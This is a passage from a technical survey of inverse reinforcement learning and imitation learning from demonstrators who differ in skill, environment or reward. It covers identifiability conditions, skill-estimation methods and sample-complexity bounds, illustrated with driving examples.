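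Kausik and colleagues suggest estimating L by counting the large eigenvalues from the first stage of their method, because L sufficiently different processes should produce L of them. The usual alternative is to fit the model with several values of L and compare the likelihoods, with a penalty for extra parameters. Kausik and colleagues warn, citing Fitzpatrick and Stewart, that likelihood-based methods can give the wrong L even with infinite data.

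The answer also depends on what counts as a difference between experts. Two drivers with the same priorities may differ in how consistently they act on them, and in a model where all experts are equally consistent, this may appear as a difference in priorities. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) therefore gives each trajectory both a reward and a temperature, which controls how random the choices are. In a one-step choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, an expert takes the better action 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 62% of the time at a temperature of 2.

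Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged, so Zhu and colleagues fix the scale of the rewards. Under further conditions, including a known environment and sufficiently long trajectories, they prove that the distribution of trajectories, which would be known with unlimited data, determines the rewards, the temperatures, the number of each and their shares. With finite data, they choose the numbers of rewards and temperatures using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. For 140 yearly migration tracks of 79 white storks, the criterion favoured four rewards and three temperatures over models with a single temperature. The true numbers for storks are unknown, but younger birds were more likely to belong to a class that flew southwest and older ones to a class that stayed in the north, as ecologists had reason to expect.

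A learner that can act and receive rewards may not need to sort the demonstrations by expert. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) considers experts who knew something that the data don't record, such as a teacher who knows how each pupil learns best. The paper's algorithm uses the demonstrations to estimate how common each hidden situation is. With a new pupil, it starts from these estimates and updates them based on what works. If teachers only used two of ten methods, the learner can concentrate on those two.

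The estimates are ambiguous in the same way as the drivers' records, because infinitely many distributions over hidden situations can fit the demonstrations exactly. When they know nothing else about the distribution, Balazadeh and colleagues choose the least informative one that fits. Their learner can use later rewards to correct a poor choice, which a learner with only demonstrations cannot do.

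### Demonstrators who differ in skill

Sometimes the labels identify the demonstrator but not his skill. If all the demonstrators are trying to do the same thing, the learner can estimate each one's skill from the pattern of agreement among them and build one policy from the best behaviour of each.

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents ILEED, a method that assumes all the demonstrators share one optimal policy. In state x, demonstrator i follows this policy with probability ρ_i(x) and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. The skill ρ_i(x) depends on how well the demonstrator's abilities match those the state requires, so one person can be good at parking and bad at overtaking. ILEED fits the policy and the skills together by maximum likelihood.

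Even unlimited data may not separate a demonstrator's skill from the policy he is following. Suppose he chooses left 70% of the time at a fork with two roads. He may be perfectly skilled at a policy that goes left 70% of the time. He may also be following a policy that always goes left, but with a skill of 0.4, meaning that he follows it 40% of the time and otherwise picks a road at random. He would then also go left 70% of the time, since 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is unique if the learner knows which abilities each state requires and the states overlap enough in these abilities. Lowering everyone's estimated skill at the fork would then also change the predictions for other states, where the data could contradict them. With more demonstrators, a wrong explanation is less likely to fit all of them.

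ILEED did better than the methods it was compared with in 21 of 23 settings. In one test, a robot arm learned to put a square nut on a rod from 300 demonstrations by six people of varying ability. With all the data, ILEED and the strongest cloning method both succeeded 78% of the time. Estimating skill was most useful when good demonstrations were missing. With only the two worst operators' data, ILEED succeeded 46.7% of the time and the cloning method 39.3%.

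In a simulated test, ILEED outperformed all three demonstrators, each of whom had mastered one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 on average, and ILEED scored 0.70. When all three had mastered every task, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94, so looking for differences in skill can slightly lower the score when there are none.

Random errors are a crude model of poor skill, since an inexperienced driver tends to make particular mistakes. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that all the demonstrators share one optimal and one suboptimal policy. Each record from demonstrator i comes from the optimal policy with probability α_i, which represents the demonstrator's skill, and otherwise from the suboptimal one.

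LEOS-IL trains a classifier to guess which demonstrator produced each record. Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data and have skills of 0.9 and 0.1. The first demonstrator then produced an optimal record with probability 0.9 and a suboptimal record with probability 0.1, so a good guess at the demonstrator also indicates the record's quality. The learner doesn't know the skills at first, so it alternates between scoring the records and estimating the skills. If all the demonstrators are equally skilled, the method has no signal to learn from, because knowing who produced a record doesn't help determine its quality.

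One symmetry remains, because swapping the optimal and suboptimal policies and replacing every α_i with 1−α_i gives exactly the same data. Pan and colleagues resolved this by asking an expert to check five records, and found that one record worked about as well. The method then trains in the environment, using its scores as rewards and improving them as it goes.

In tests of LEOS-IL, six simulated demonstrators supplied 5,000 samples each. When their skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, LEOS-IL scored about 6,085 in a task with a four-legged robot, compared with 1,744 for the best competing method that used the same mixed data and 1,428 for ILEED. A standard method trained only on the optimal records scored 5,660. When all the skills were between 0.05 and 0.15, the first stage's skill estimates were off by around 0.1 in most tasks, which is as large as the skills themselves. Depending on the task,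 43% to 79% of the records that stage marked as optimal were optimal. Practice in the environment raised that share to between 88% and almost 100%, and LEOS-IL still scored about 5,932 in the robot task.

The comparison favours LEOS-IL because the researchers generated the data by mixing two policies, exactly as the method assumes, and because ILEED can't train by interacting with the environment. The results give little evidence of how either method would handle people whose mistakes are all different.

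Both methods also assume that there is one right way to act. If nine fast drivers and one careful driver supply the data, ILEED would tend to attribute the careful driver's braking at amber lights to a lack of skill and learn to drive through them. More data would only reinforce this mistake. A method that assumes experts differ in their priorities can make the opposite mistake, treating a bad driver's lack of skill as a difference in priorities and learning a separate policy that imitates him.

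## Experts who behave differently but share one reward

When experts share a reward, as the drivers with and without a trailer may, differences in their behaviour can help a learner find that reward. The second driver may provide information that the learner would never get from the first, however long it observed him.

### What one expert leaves open

Suppose a driver comes to a fork where the coast road leads to a filling station and the inland road doesn't. Let a and b be the rewards for driving on the coast road and the inland road, and p the reward for reaching the filling station one step later. The driver always takes the coast road. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, his choice implies that a + 0.9p is at least b, but he may like the road or want the petrol. Observing another 10,000 trips would only confirm the same inequality.

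The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. If a, b and p can each be anything between 0 and 1, 81.5% of the combinations are feasible. Suppose a second driver with the same reward reaches the fork when the station is closed and takes the inland road. Then b is at least a, so the first driver must have wanted the petrol, and only 31.5% of the combinations remain. If the second driver had taken the coast road anyway, a would be at least b, and 50% would remain.

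Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an exact description of this set. In the discounted setting, a reward is feasible if it has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a)V(s') − ζ(s,a),

where p(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s' and the sum runs over all next states. V can assign any number to each state. ζ(s,a) is zero for the actions the expert takes and any non-negative number for the others, as long as the rewards stay within their permitted range.

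The V terms don't affect behaviour because all but the first cancel out. Over a trip through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they add up to V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + …, which equals V(s₀) whatever the driver does. ζ(s,a) is how much worse an untaken action is than the expert's own. Since the expert never takes that action, the learner can't tell whether it is slightly worse or far worse.

More data only makes the learner's estimate of the feasible set more accurate. Metelli and colleagues consider a learner that can query any state and action at any step and then sees the next state and the expert's choice. With S states, A actions and H steps, the learner needs at least on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² queries to estimate the set to within ε. Querying every state and action equally often matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

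Assuming that the reward depends only on the state makes the set smaller but can make the estimate unstable. In another of their examples, a driver chooses a road that leads to the coast 50.1% of the time over one that leads there 50% of the time, and both otherwise lead inland. He must then like the coast at least as much as the inland destination. But if a learner estimates the 50.1% as 49.9%, it will infer that he likes the inland destination at least as much as the coast.

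### When two experts determine the reward

Many results on identifying rewards assume that the expert's choices are slightly random. The expert maximises his return plus λ times the entropy of his choices, which measures how random they are. He then takes better actions more often but never rules out the others, so we can infer how strong his preferences are from how often he takes each action. With λ = 1, a driver who takes the coast road 73% of the time values it about 1 more than the inland road, because log(0.73/0.27) is about 1. His behaviour determines how much better or worse each action is than the others, but the V terms still cancel.

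In the running example, with 1,000 states and ten actions, the reward consists of 10,000 numbers. The expert's policy determines nine differences between action values in each state, or 9,000 in total, and leaves 1,000 numbers free. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition under which a second expert with the same reward removes this freedom. For expert i, with policy πᵢ, transition probabilities Tᵢ and discount factor γᵢ, the reward must satisfy

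r(s,a) = λ log πᵢ(a|s) + vᵢ(s) − γᵢ Σ Tᵢ(s'|s,a)vᵢ(s')

for some unknown values vᵢ. Both experts have the same r, so the right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. This gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when 2|S|−1 of the equations are independent. In the running example, 1,999 of the 10,000 equations must be independent. The constant always remains unknown, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes anyone's behaviour.

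Two experts with the same discount factor in identical environments fail this condition because their equations are the same. A small difference between the environments isn't enough either. If they differ in k states, V must satisfy at most k|A| further equations to stay undetectable. These equations can leave only the constant undetermined only if k|A| is at least |S|−1. With 1,000 states and ten actions, the environments must differ in at least 100 states, so closing one filling station can't determine the whole reward.

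The experts can also share an environment but have different discount factors. A patient driver might take a slow road now to reach a better one later, while an impatient driver with the same reward would not. Rolland and colleagues show that two such experts' behavior determines the reward if the actions have sufficiently varied consequences. This means that whenever states are assigned values that are not all equal, two actions in at least one state must lead to different expected values.

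No number of experts is enough to identify the full reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes by itself. A driver may enjoy sunshine, but he can't cause it, so his enjoyment doesn't affect his choices in any environment. Missing this part of the reward does no harm if the learner can't control the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition, under which any reward compatible with two experts produces an optimal policy in a particular third environment.

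If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner has fewer numbers to determine, and less varied experts may be enough. But the theory assumes in every case that the learner knows each expert's action probabilities exactly, so it doesn't establish how many demonstrations the learner needs.

### The environments must differ by enough

With a finite number of demonstrations, passing the test of Rolland and colleagues doesn't guarantee a useful reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with an example that has two states and two actions. The true reward is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. In one expert's environment, the actions don't affect the next state, so the expert chooses at random. In the other expert's environment, one action in the first state raises the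 probability of staying there by β, but the actions otherwise make no difference.

The two environments satisfy the condition for any β above zero. But with β = 0.01 and λ = 1, the second expert's choices in the first state split about 50.2% to 49.8%, while a learner with the reversed reward would predict 49.8% to 50.2%. It would take about 50,000 observations of that state just to reduce the standard error to 0.2 percentage points, which is how far each split is from even. In a third environment, where the actions matter more, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 in return, where the total reward can be at most 10.

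Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are. For each expert, the changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour form a flat space with |S| dimensions. With two experts, only changes that lie in both spaces are undetectable. If the spaces meet at a small angle, a large change can lie close to both and be hard to detect. The relevant angle θ is the second principal angle between the spaces, because the first is always zero, as both spaces contain the changes that add a constant to the reward.

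Suppose the learner finds a reward under which each expert falls short of optimal by at most ε̂. A policy trained on this reward in any environment then loses at most

ε̂ / (c·sin²(θ/2))

under the true reward, where c depends on the problem. For θ = 90°, 1/sin²(θ/2) is 2, and for θ = 10° it is about 132. At the smaller angle, the learner therefore has to make ε̂ 66 times smaller to get the same guarantee.

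To find such a reward, the algorithm repeatedly computes a good policy for its current reward in each environment, compares it with the demonstrations, and raises the reward for what the experts do more often than that policy does. With K experts, on the order of K·log(|S||A|/δ)/ε̂² trajectories from each are enough. Because ε̂ is squared, reducing the angle from 90° to 10° multiplies the number of trajectories by about 4,300. The total across all experts grows with K², so adding experts can also raise it unless they provide a pair of environments with a larger angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their guarantee may be loose for more than two experts.

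The guarantee also assumes that the learner can interact with each environment and that every policy visits every state often enough. Its constant, c, makes it useless for planning how much data to collect. With the usual form of entropy, 1/c includes a factor of |S|·|A|^(2+1/(1−γ)), which is 10¹⁵ in the running example. A different measure of randomness avoids this exponential growth with the horizon. These are worst-case figures, and the researchers leave open whether better constants are possible.

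The result still points to a difference between cloning a policy and learning a reward. A deterministic expert needs the least data to clone, but the guarantee here for learning the reward gets worse as the experts become more consistent. We can estimate how strongly a driver prefers the coast road if he takes it 73% of the time, but not if he always takes it.

In windy-grid experiments, the researchers recorded one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, then tested the learned reward in a south wind and in a calm grid with relabelled actions. The reward transferred better when stronger wind made the experts' environments more different. A reward learned from one expert can also work in similar environments, but part of the error bound then depends on how much the new environment differs from the expert's, and more data doesn't reduce that part.

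### Choosing where to watch the expert

A learner that can choose the expert's environment can look for the most informative differences. A driving simulator, for example, can easily make the road icy, whereas each demonstration takes up a person's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing from a fixed list of environments.

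The method begins with a warm-up, going through all the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then uses this estimate to calculate how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would change if the reward were slightly different. It chooses the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. After each batch of demonstrations, it updates the estimate and chooses again.

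After n rounds with m trajectories each, the loss in the worst environment on the list is of order

d*·d_U / (nm),

apart from logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent parts of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and d* is a measure of how noisy the demonstrations are. The number of environments doesn't appear. If d* and d_U are both 10, a loss of 0.05 takes on the order of 2,000 trajectories, whether the list has 20 environments or 20,000. For a learner that keeps going through the whole list, Villin and colleagues can only guarantee a loss of order d* times the number of environments, divided by nm. With 1,000 environments, that means on the order of 200,000 trajectories.

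However, the length of the warm-up depends on the number of environments, because the learner has to visit each one at least once. The required warm-up also grows steeply with the length of a trajectory, and the guarantee applies only if the warm-up takes at most half the rounds. The learner must also know how every environment works, which features make up the reward, and how random the expert's choices are. A wrong assumption about the randomness adds an error that more data don't remove. A similar permanent error occurs in an environment outside the list if the reward matters there in ways that none of the listed environments can reveal.

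In practice, the warm-up may be unnecessary. Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes in which three goals had different rewards. Without a warm-up, the method needed 20 trajectories to do as well as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. With a warm-up lasting a third of the budget, it caught up after about 60 trajectories.

The method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the places other than the goals have the same reward. When the available environments all revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference.

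If the learner can also set part of the reward, it can determine the rest with very few demonstrations. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh consider a person who has the same hidden reward, such as one for courtesy on the road, in a series of tasks. Each task adds a known reward of its own, such as one for parking. One person in several environments is as useful to the learner as several people with the same reward.

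Their learner designs tasks in which the person, in each state, can either stay forever or move to a reference state with zero reward. If a state's hidden reward is 0.3 and the task adds −0.5 to it, the person leaves, which shows that the hidden reward is at most 0.5. The next task adds a different amount. Each task halves the range of possible values in every state at once, so seven tasks are enough to cut an initial range of −1 to 1 to an error below 0.01. The number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states, but each demonstration must show the person's choice in every state, so with 1,000 states, seven demonstrations contain about 7,000 choices.

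When the learner can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues have it act for the person and receive a demonstration whenever its policy falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction rules out half the region. With d unknown numbers in the reward, the learner makes at most 2d(d+1)·log(4√d/ε) mistakes, or about 1,600 for d = 10 and ε = 0.01. In the worst case, any learner makes a number of mistakes of order d·log(1/ε), so a better method might need far fewer corrections. If the tasks are all alike, the learner may never identify the reward, but it will still stop making mistakes on them. Someone has to check every policy, and the bound is higher if that person shows single trajectories instead of complete behaviour.

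### Experts who fall short by a known amount

Experts in the same environment can also provide different information about a shared reward if some are less skilled. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that the learner knows which expert is optimal and, for each other expert i, knows an upper limit ξᵢ on how much less return that expert gets than the optimal one from any starting state.

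In the smallest example, the optimal expert takes one action, a weaker expert takes another, and both actions lead to the same place. The optimal expert's choice shows that the first action's reward is at least as high as the second's. The weaker expert shows that the difference is at most ξ. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ = 0.1, this rules out 81% of the rewards that the optimal expert alone had left feasible. Similarly, watching a driving instructor who never brakes late doesn't reveal how bad late braking is, but if a pupil brakes late and still drives almost as well, it can't be very bad.

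In general, each weaker expert limits ζ for the actions that he takes and the optimal expert doesn't. If he takes action a in state s with probability πᵢ(a|s), then ζ(s,a) is at most

ξᵢ / (dᵢ(s)·πᵢ(a|s)),

where dᵢ(s) is his discounted number of visits to s, starting from whichever state makes this number largest. For ξ = 0.5 and dᵢ(s) = 1, the limit is 0.5 if he always takes the action and 5 if he takes it a tenth of the time. With γ = 0.9, the limit without him would be 10. A weaker expert who acts exactly like the optimal one adds nothing, and neither does one who might lose up to 10.

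These limits leave V free, and they can never rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, because nobody loses anything under it. As ξ shrinks, the remaining rewards make the experts' actions closer in value. The learner also needs to know ξ in units of the reward it is trying to find, which is hard with human drivers unless someone can already score their driving.

To estimate the smaller set, the learner needs at least as many queries as for a single expert, a number of order

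SA(S + log(1/δ)) / (ε²(1−γ)²).

In the running example, this is about 4 billion queries, ignoring constant factors, even for an error of 0.5 in rewards between 0 and 1. Most of these queries are used to learn where each action leads, since a single observation shows what a deterministic expert does.

Poiani and colleagues prove a second lower bound for the weaker experts. Let π_min be the smallest probability with which any of them takes one of their actions, and let q be the largest ξᵢ divided by π_min. If q is below 1, the bound is of order q²S·log(1/δ)/(ε²π_min). The bound doesn't depend on the number of experts, because each query returns an action from every expert. But in a slightly different version of the problem, the learner needs this many samples from each weaker expert, so the total grows in proportion to their number.

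For π_min = 0.1 and ξ = 0.05, the second bound is about 30,000 samples per expert, again ignoring constants. This is tiny compared with the 4 billion queries, so an extra expert adds little to the total if the learner also has to discover how the roads work. The extra samples would matter more if the learner already knew the roads, especially with experts who take some actions very rarely.

Querying every state and action equally often is optimal up to logarithmic factors when every ξᵢ is at most π_min. The weaker experts also rule out the most rewards in these cases. For larger ξᵢ, the method's guarantee is worse than the lower bound, and Poiani and colleagues don't know which of the two can be improved.

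### When any correct answer will do

A learner that only wants one good policy doesn't have to resolve all this ambiguity. In the one-step problem of Joshi and colleagues, the learner has a list of M candidate rewards, one of which is true, and each specifies which answers are correct. After n correct demonstrations, with probability at least 1−δ, the learner's error rate is at most

(16·log M + 12·log(2/δ)) / n.

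For an error rate of 5% and 95% confidence, about 5,300 demonstrations are enough with a million candidates, and about 9,700 with a trillion. The questions must be independent draws, but the demonstrators may choose their answers in any way, even in response to earlier answers, as long as every answer is correct.

The learner starts with a weight of 1 on every candidate reward. For each question, it adds up the weights of the candidates that accept each possible answer, and gives the answer with the highest total. It then sees the demonstrated answer, removes every candidate that rejects it, and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the learner's answer. The other weights stay the same. The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct.

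The total weight never rises. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the candidates that accept only its answer have at least as much weight as those that accept only the demonstration. Removing the first group therefore subtracts at least as much weight as doubling the second adds. Whenever the learner is wrong, the weight of the true reward doubles. That weight can't exceed the initial total of M, so the learner makes at most log₂ M mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates. To answer new questions, the learner picks at random one of the policies it used while learning.

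Maximum likelihood can fail when applied in either of two natural ways. The first allows any policy whose answers are all accepted by a single candidate reward. Suppose the true reward accepts only the answer 0, while a second candidate accepts both 0 and 1. Every demonstration shows 0, which fits both candidates. A maximum-likelihood policy can therefore answer 1 on any question that isn't in the data. If nearly all future questions are new, it can be wrong nearly every time. The weighted vote answers 0, because both candidates accept it.

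The second way considers only one policy per candidate, which picks uniformly from the answers that the candidate accepts. Suppose there is one question with 40 possible answers, and the demonstrator always gives the same one. The true reward accepts this answer and 20 others. A false candidate accepts the demonstrated answer and the 19 wrong ones. The false candidate's policy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/20, while the true reward's policy gives it 1/21, so the false candidate has the higher likelihood however many demonstrations there are. The resulting policy is right only 5% of the time. The vote again gives the demonstrated answer, which both candidates accept.

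In both examples, the weighted vote finds a correct answer without the learner finding out which reward is true. But the guarantee holds only if the true reward is on the list, and it covers only single-step problems and those in which each action has a fixed result, such as writing a text word by word. The simple version of the algorithm also has to keep a weight for every candidate reward, which is impractical for a trillion candidates.

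### Differences whose cause the learner knows

Differences between experts help to identify a shared reward mainly when the learner knows what caused them. Suppose a driver waits at a slip road because the car is towing a trailer. If the records don't mention the trailer, the learner will attribute the wait to a reward that puts more weight on safety, and data from more trips with the trailer will reinforce this mistake.

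An unknown cause also adds quantities to estimate. If the learner doesn't know how a car handles with a trailer, each of the 10,000 combinations of state and action has its own unknown distribution over 1,000 next states. The trailer driver's trips provide some of this information, but very little about manoeuvres he avoids. An unknown discount factor adds only one number per expert. When experts differ in skill, a weaker driver narrows the feasible set only if the learner knows a limit on his loss.

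A learner can infer a lot about the reward from differences in style if it knows that both experts are optimal. Suppose two drivers reach the fork with the filling station open, and one takes the coast road while the other goes inland. If neither is making a mistake, a + 0.9p must equal b, which is a much stronger constraint than the inequality from one driver. If one of them may be mistaken by an unknown amount, the same two choices don't show which road is better.

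## Experts who each have a different reward

If the fast driver and the careful driver have unrelated rewards, the fast driver's trips provide no information about how much the careful driver values safety, so the learner has to infer a separate reward for each. This may still take less data than cloning them, because a few numbers can describe a reward that leads to complicated behaviour.

### Ten numbers per driver instead of a table

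An unrestricted reward in the running example consists of 10,000 numbers. Suppose instead that every driver's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed, fuel use and the distance to the car in front:

r(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a).

All drivers share the same features φ, but each driver has different weights θ. With ten features, the learner has to find ten weights per driver, whether the road network has 1,000 states or a million.

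As in the method for like-minded teachers, the learner can summarise each driver's behaviour by averaging each of the d feature totals across their trips. The precision of these averages depends on the number of trips and how much the totals vary between trips, not on |X|.

The amount of data needed still depends on the number of experts. If L drivers have unrelated weights on d features, there are Ld numbers to estimate, or 200 for 20 drivers and ten features. As with unrelated policies, one driver's trips don't help estimate another's weights.

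### How fast the error falls

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) works out how many trajectories the learner needs from one such expert. The learner knows the environment and sees n independent trajectories. As in the results on identifying a shared reward, it assumes that the expert maximises his return plus λ times the entropy of his choices. It then chooses the reward weights for which the expert's score on this objective is closest to the best policy's. The best policy for those weights has the same average feature totals as the demonstrations, unless the limits on the weights prevent this.

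Earlier error bounds for methods of this kind shrank in proportion to 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for both the squared error in the weights and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. The learner's loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, and noise in the averages shifts its minimum by an amount of order 1/√n. Near the minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so it rises by only about 1/n. Much of the proof shows that the curvature doesn't change too quickly near the minimum.

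If each action has a fixed result and the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the average divergence is about d/(2n) for large n. By a standard inequality, the average return gap is then at most √(d/(4n)) times the largest possible return. With ten features, 1,000 trajectories bring this bound down to 5% of the largest possible return. With 100 features it takes 10,000 trajectories, and 20 unrelated drivers, each with 100 features, require 200,000 in total. Halving the bound takes four times as many trajectories. The fast rate for the divergence is therefore consistent with needing on the order of 1/ε² trajectories to learn from stochastic experts.

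The dependence on d is unavoidable in this setting. Even if the learner already knows that the weights lie in a tiny neighbourhood, any method has at least a 50% chance of a squared error of order λd/n when n is large. This error counts a direction in the space of weights more if it has more influence on behaviour. If scenic roads are hardly ever a real alternative, the learner can be badly wrong about how much a driver likes scenery and still have a small error by this measure. With the same estimate, the learner would make worse mistakes in a region where scenic roads are common.

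The upper bound applies only once n passes a threshold, which is higher when some combination of weights has little influence on behaviour. If no weighting of the features explains the expert, the learner approaches the weighting that comes closest, and more data does not remove the remaining difference.

Randomness in the environment can also slow learning. Two trips by the same driver may take very different times because of traffic lights, even if he makes the same choices. The method compares feature totals, so this variation adds noise, and the number that replaces d in the bound can be much larger than d. Maximum likelihood avoids the problem by scoring each choice in the state where the driver made it. But with random transitions, its loss is in general no longer convex (bowl-shaped), and the search can get stuck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical method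 can make the best use of the data in this case.

### When a reward is no cheaper than a policy

Whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy depends on which of the two is simpler. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that cloning also reaches a rate of order d/n if d features describe the policy directly. A driver who weighs up time, tolls and fuel may take a different kind of turn at each of 1,000 junctions, but the three weights explain every turn. One rule describes the policy of a driver who keeps to the left lane out of habit, but perhaps no weighting of time, tolls and fuel would produce it.

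Even when the reward is simple, learning the whole feasible reward set, meaning every reward under which the expert is optimal, can take too much data. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) studies this problem in linear MDPs, where known features determine both the rewards and the transitions. This assumption makes many reinforcement learning problems with huge state spaces manageable, but here the learner may still need at least as many expert samples as there are states, even if it can ask for the expert's action in any state.

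Their proof uses a problem with one step, two actions and a single unknown number, θ, which lies between −1 and 1. At every junction, turning left earns θ and turning right earns 0. If the expert turns left at all 1,000 junctions, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If he turns right at one of them and left at the rest, θ must be 0, because both actions are optimal only when they earn the same reward. A learner that has seen the expert turn left at 999 junctions still can't tell which of the two sets is correct. The linear structure restricts the reward and the environment but not the expert's policy. A learner that knows the policy in every state doesn't face this obstacle.

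The bound depends on treating compatibility as all or nothing. If the junctions are equally common and θ is 1, an expert who turns right at one of them loses only 0.001 on average. Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose measuring how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under a given reward. If the reward for cake is 1, a person who eats a muffin falls short by 0.01 when the reward for muffins is 0.99, and by 1 when it is 0. The feasible set excludes both reward functions, although the first is almost right.

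To estimate the shortfall, their algorithm computes the expert's average return under the reward from the demonstrations. It then explores the environment to estimate the best possible return, and subtracts. In a linear MDP with H steps, the number of expert trajectories is of order

H³d·log(1/δ)/ε²,

apart from logarithms, and |X| doesn't appear. Exploration takes a further number of order H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε². With L experts in the same environment, only the expert trajectories multiply by L, since a single round of exploration gives the best return for every reward. If the aim is just to test a short list of rewards, the number of expert trajectories grows with the logarithm of the length of the list and doesn't depend on d either.

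This solves an easier problem than finding a person's reward. A reward of zero everywhere has no shortfall, and a planner that used the first muffin reward would choose cake. The estimate also requires the learner to explore. Suppose an expert always takes the main road and nobody has recorded where the side road leads. Under the reward in question, he is making a serious mistake only if the side road leads somewhere far better. Lazzati and colleagues show that even infinitely many records of the main road can't show whether it does. The learner can then give only a best and a worst case, unless someone else's records cover the side road.

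A learner could also try to learn the expert's value function, which lies between a reward and a policy. It gives the total future reward the expert can expect after each action if he continues in his usual way. Like a reward, it does not depend on arbitrary choices between equally good actions, and it already accounts for where each action leads. But Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that a simple value function is not enough when the learner has only a fixed set of demonstrations. They construct problems with two steps and of order |X| states, in which the learner knows that the expert's value function is one of two candidates. Any method still needs of order |X|/ε trajectories. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.1, this is on the order of 10,000 trajectories.

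For example, suppose a driver can turn left or right at a junction. Left leads to a destination worth 1, and right leads to a second junction where one exit is worth 1 and the other nothing. The expert knows the correct exit, so both turns are worth 1 to him, and he always goes left. His trips never pass the second junction, the only place where the two candidate value functions differ. A learner that chooses actions by their value alone will go right half the time and then pick the wrong exit half the time, so it loses 1/4 on average no matter how many trips it has seen. Viano and colleagues prove a permanent loss of at least this size for a broad group of methods that turn values into action probabilities.

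A learner that cloned the expert would avoid the loss here by copying the left turn. But with 1,000 possible starting junctions, it would need demonstrations from nearly all of them. Cloning does remove the obstacle if the learner chooses from a small class of policies that includes the expert's. Demonstrations that cover every relevant state can also remove it when the expert is optimal, but Viano and colleagues don't consider this condition easy to meet in practice.

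The learner can also ask questions. In the example, one question at the second junction identifies the correct value function. The researchers' algorithm, OVI, learns one step of the journey at a time. It drives to that step using what it has learned so far and asks the expert what he would do there. It then repeatedly finds the candidate value function that gives the expert's answers the largest advantage over its own policy, and shifts its policy towards the actions to which this function gives high values. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with a power of the horizon, but not with |X|. The basic version has a factor of 1/ε⁴, which a variant reduces to 1/ε².

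In four simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues gave the expert a neural network with 64 neurons per layer and the learners networks with between 2 and 64. Each learner received either ten expert trajectories or ten rounds of expert answers along its own trajectories. The methods that copy actions did well with 64 neurons but got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI still performed well with two. In a separate synthetic problem, OVI soon matched the expert's return, but its trajectories did not become any more like the expert's. Matching the return is enough for learning one good policy, but a learner that has to reproduce how each of 20 people drives would need more than that.

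Even complete knowledge of the reward may not help much. Viano and colleagues also construct two-step problems in which the learner is given the exact reward and can question the expert, yet still needs on the order of |X|/ε rounds. The reward identifies the good destinations, but the learner must still find out which turn leads to them, separately for each starting junction. With a map, it could plan a route instead. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a program that writes text word by word, which already has the map because each new word is simply added after the previous ones.

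### A few components that everyone shares

People's rewards are rarely unrelated. Most drivers dislike delay, danger and discomfort, and differ mainly in how much each of these matters to them. We can write driver l's weights as

θ_l = w_l1·b₁ + … + w_lk·b_k,

where each component b is a list of d weights common to everyone, and the k numbers w_l belong to driver l. One component might combine braking distance, speed in fog and the gap to the next car into something like safety. The fast and the careful driver, with their weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on speed and safety, are an example with k = 2.

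With 1,000 people and 100 features, a separate reward for each person requires 100,000 parameters. Building the rewards from five shared components reduces this to 5,500, with 500 for the components (5 × 100) and 5,000 for the personal weightings (1,000 × 5).

| People | Separate rewards | Five shared components |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 510 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5,500 |

Sharing reduces the total number of parameters when there are at least six people. Each additional person adds five parameters instead of 100. Grouping people by intent is a special case in which each person's weighting includes only one component.

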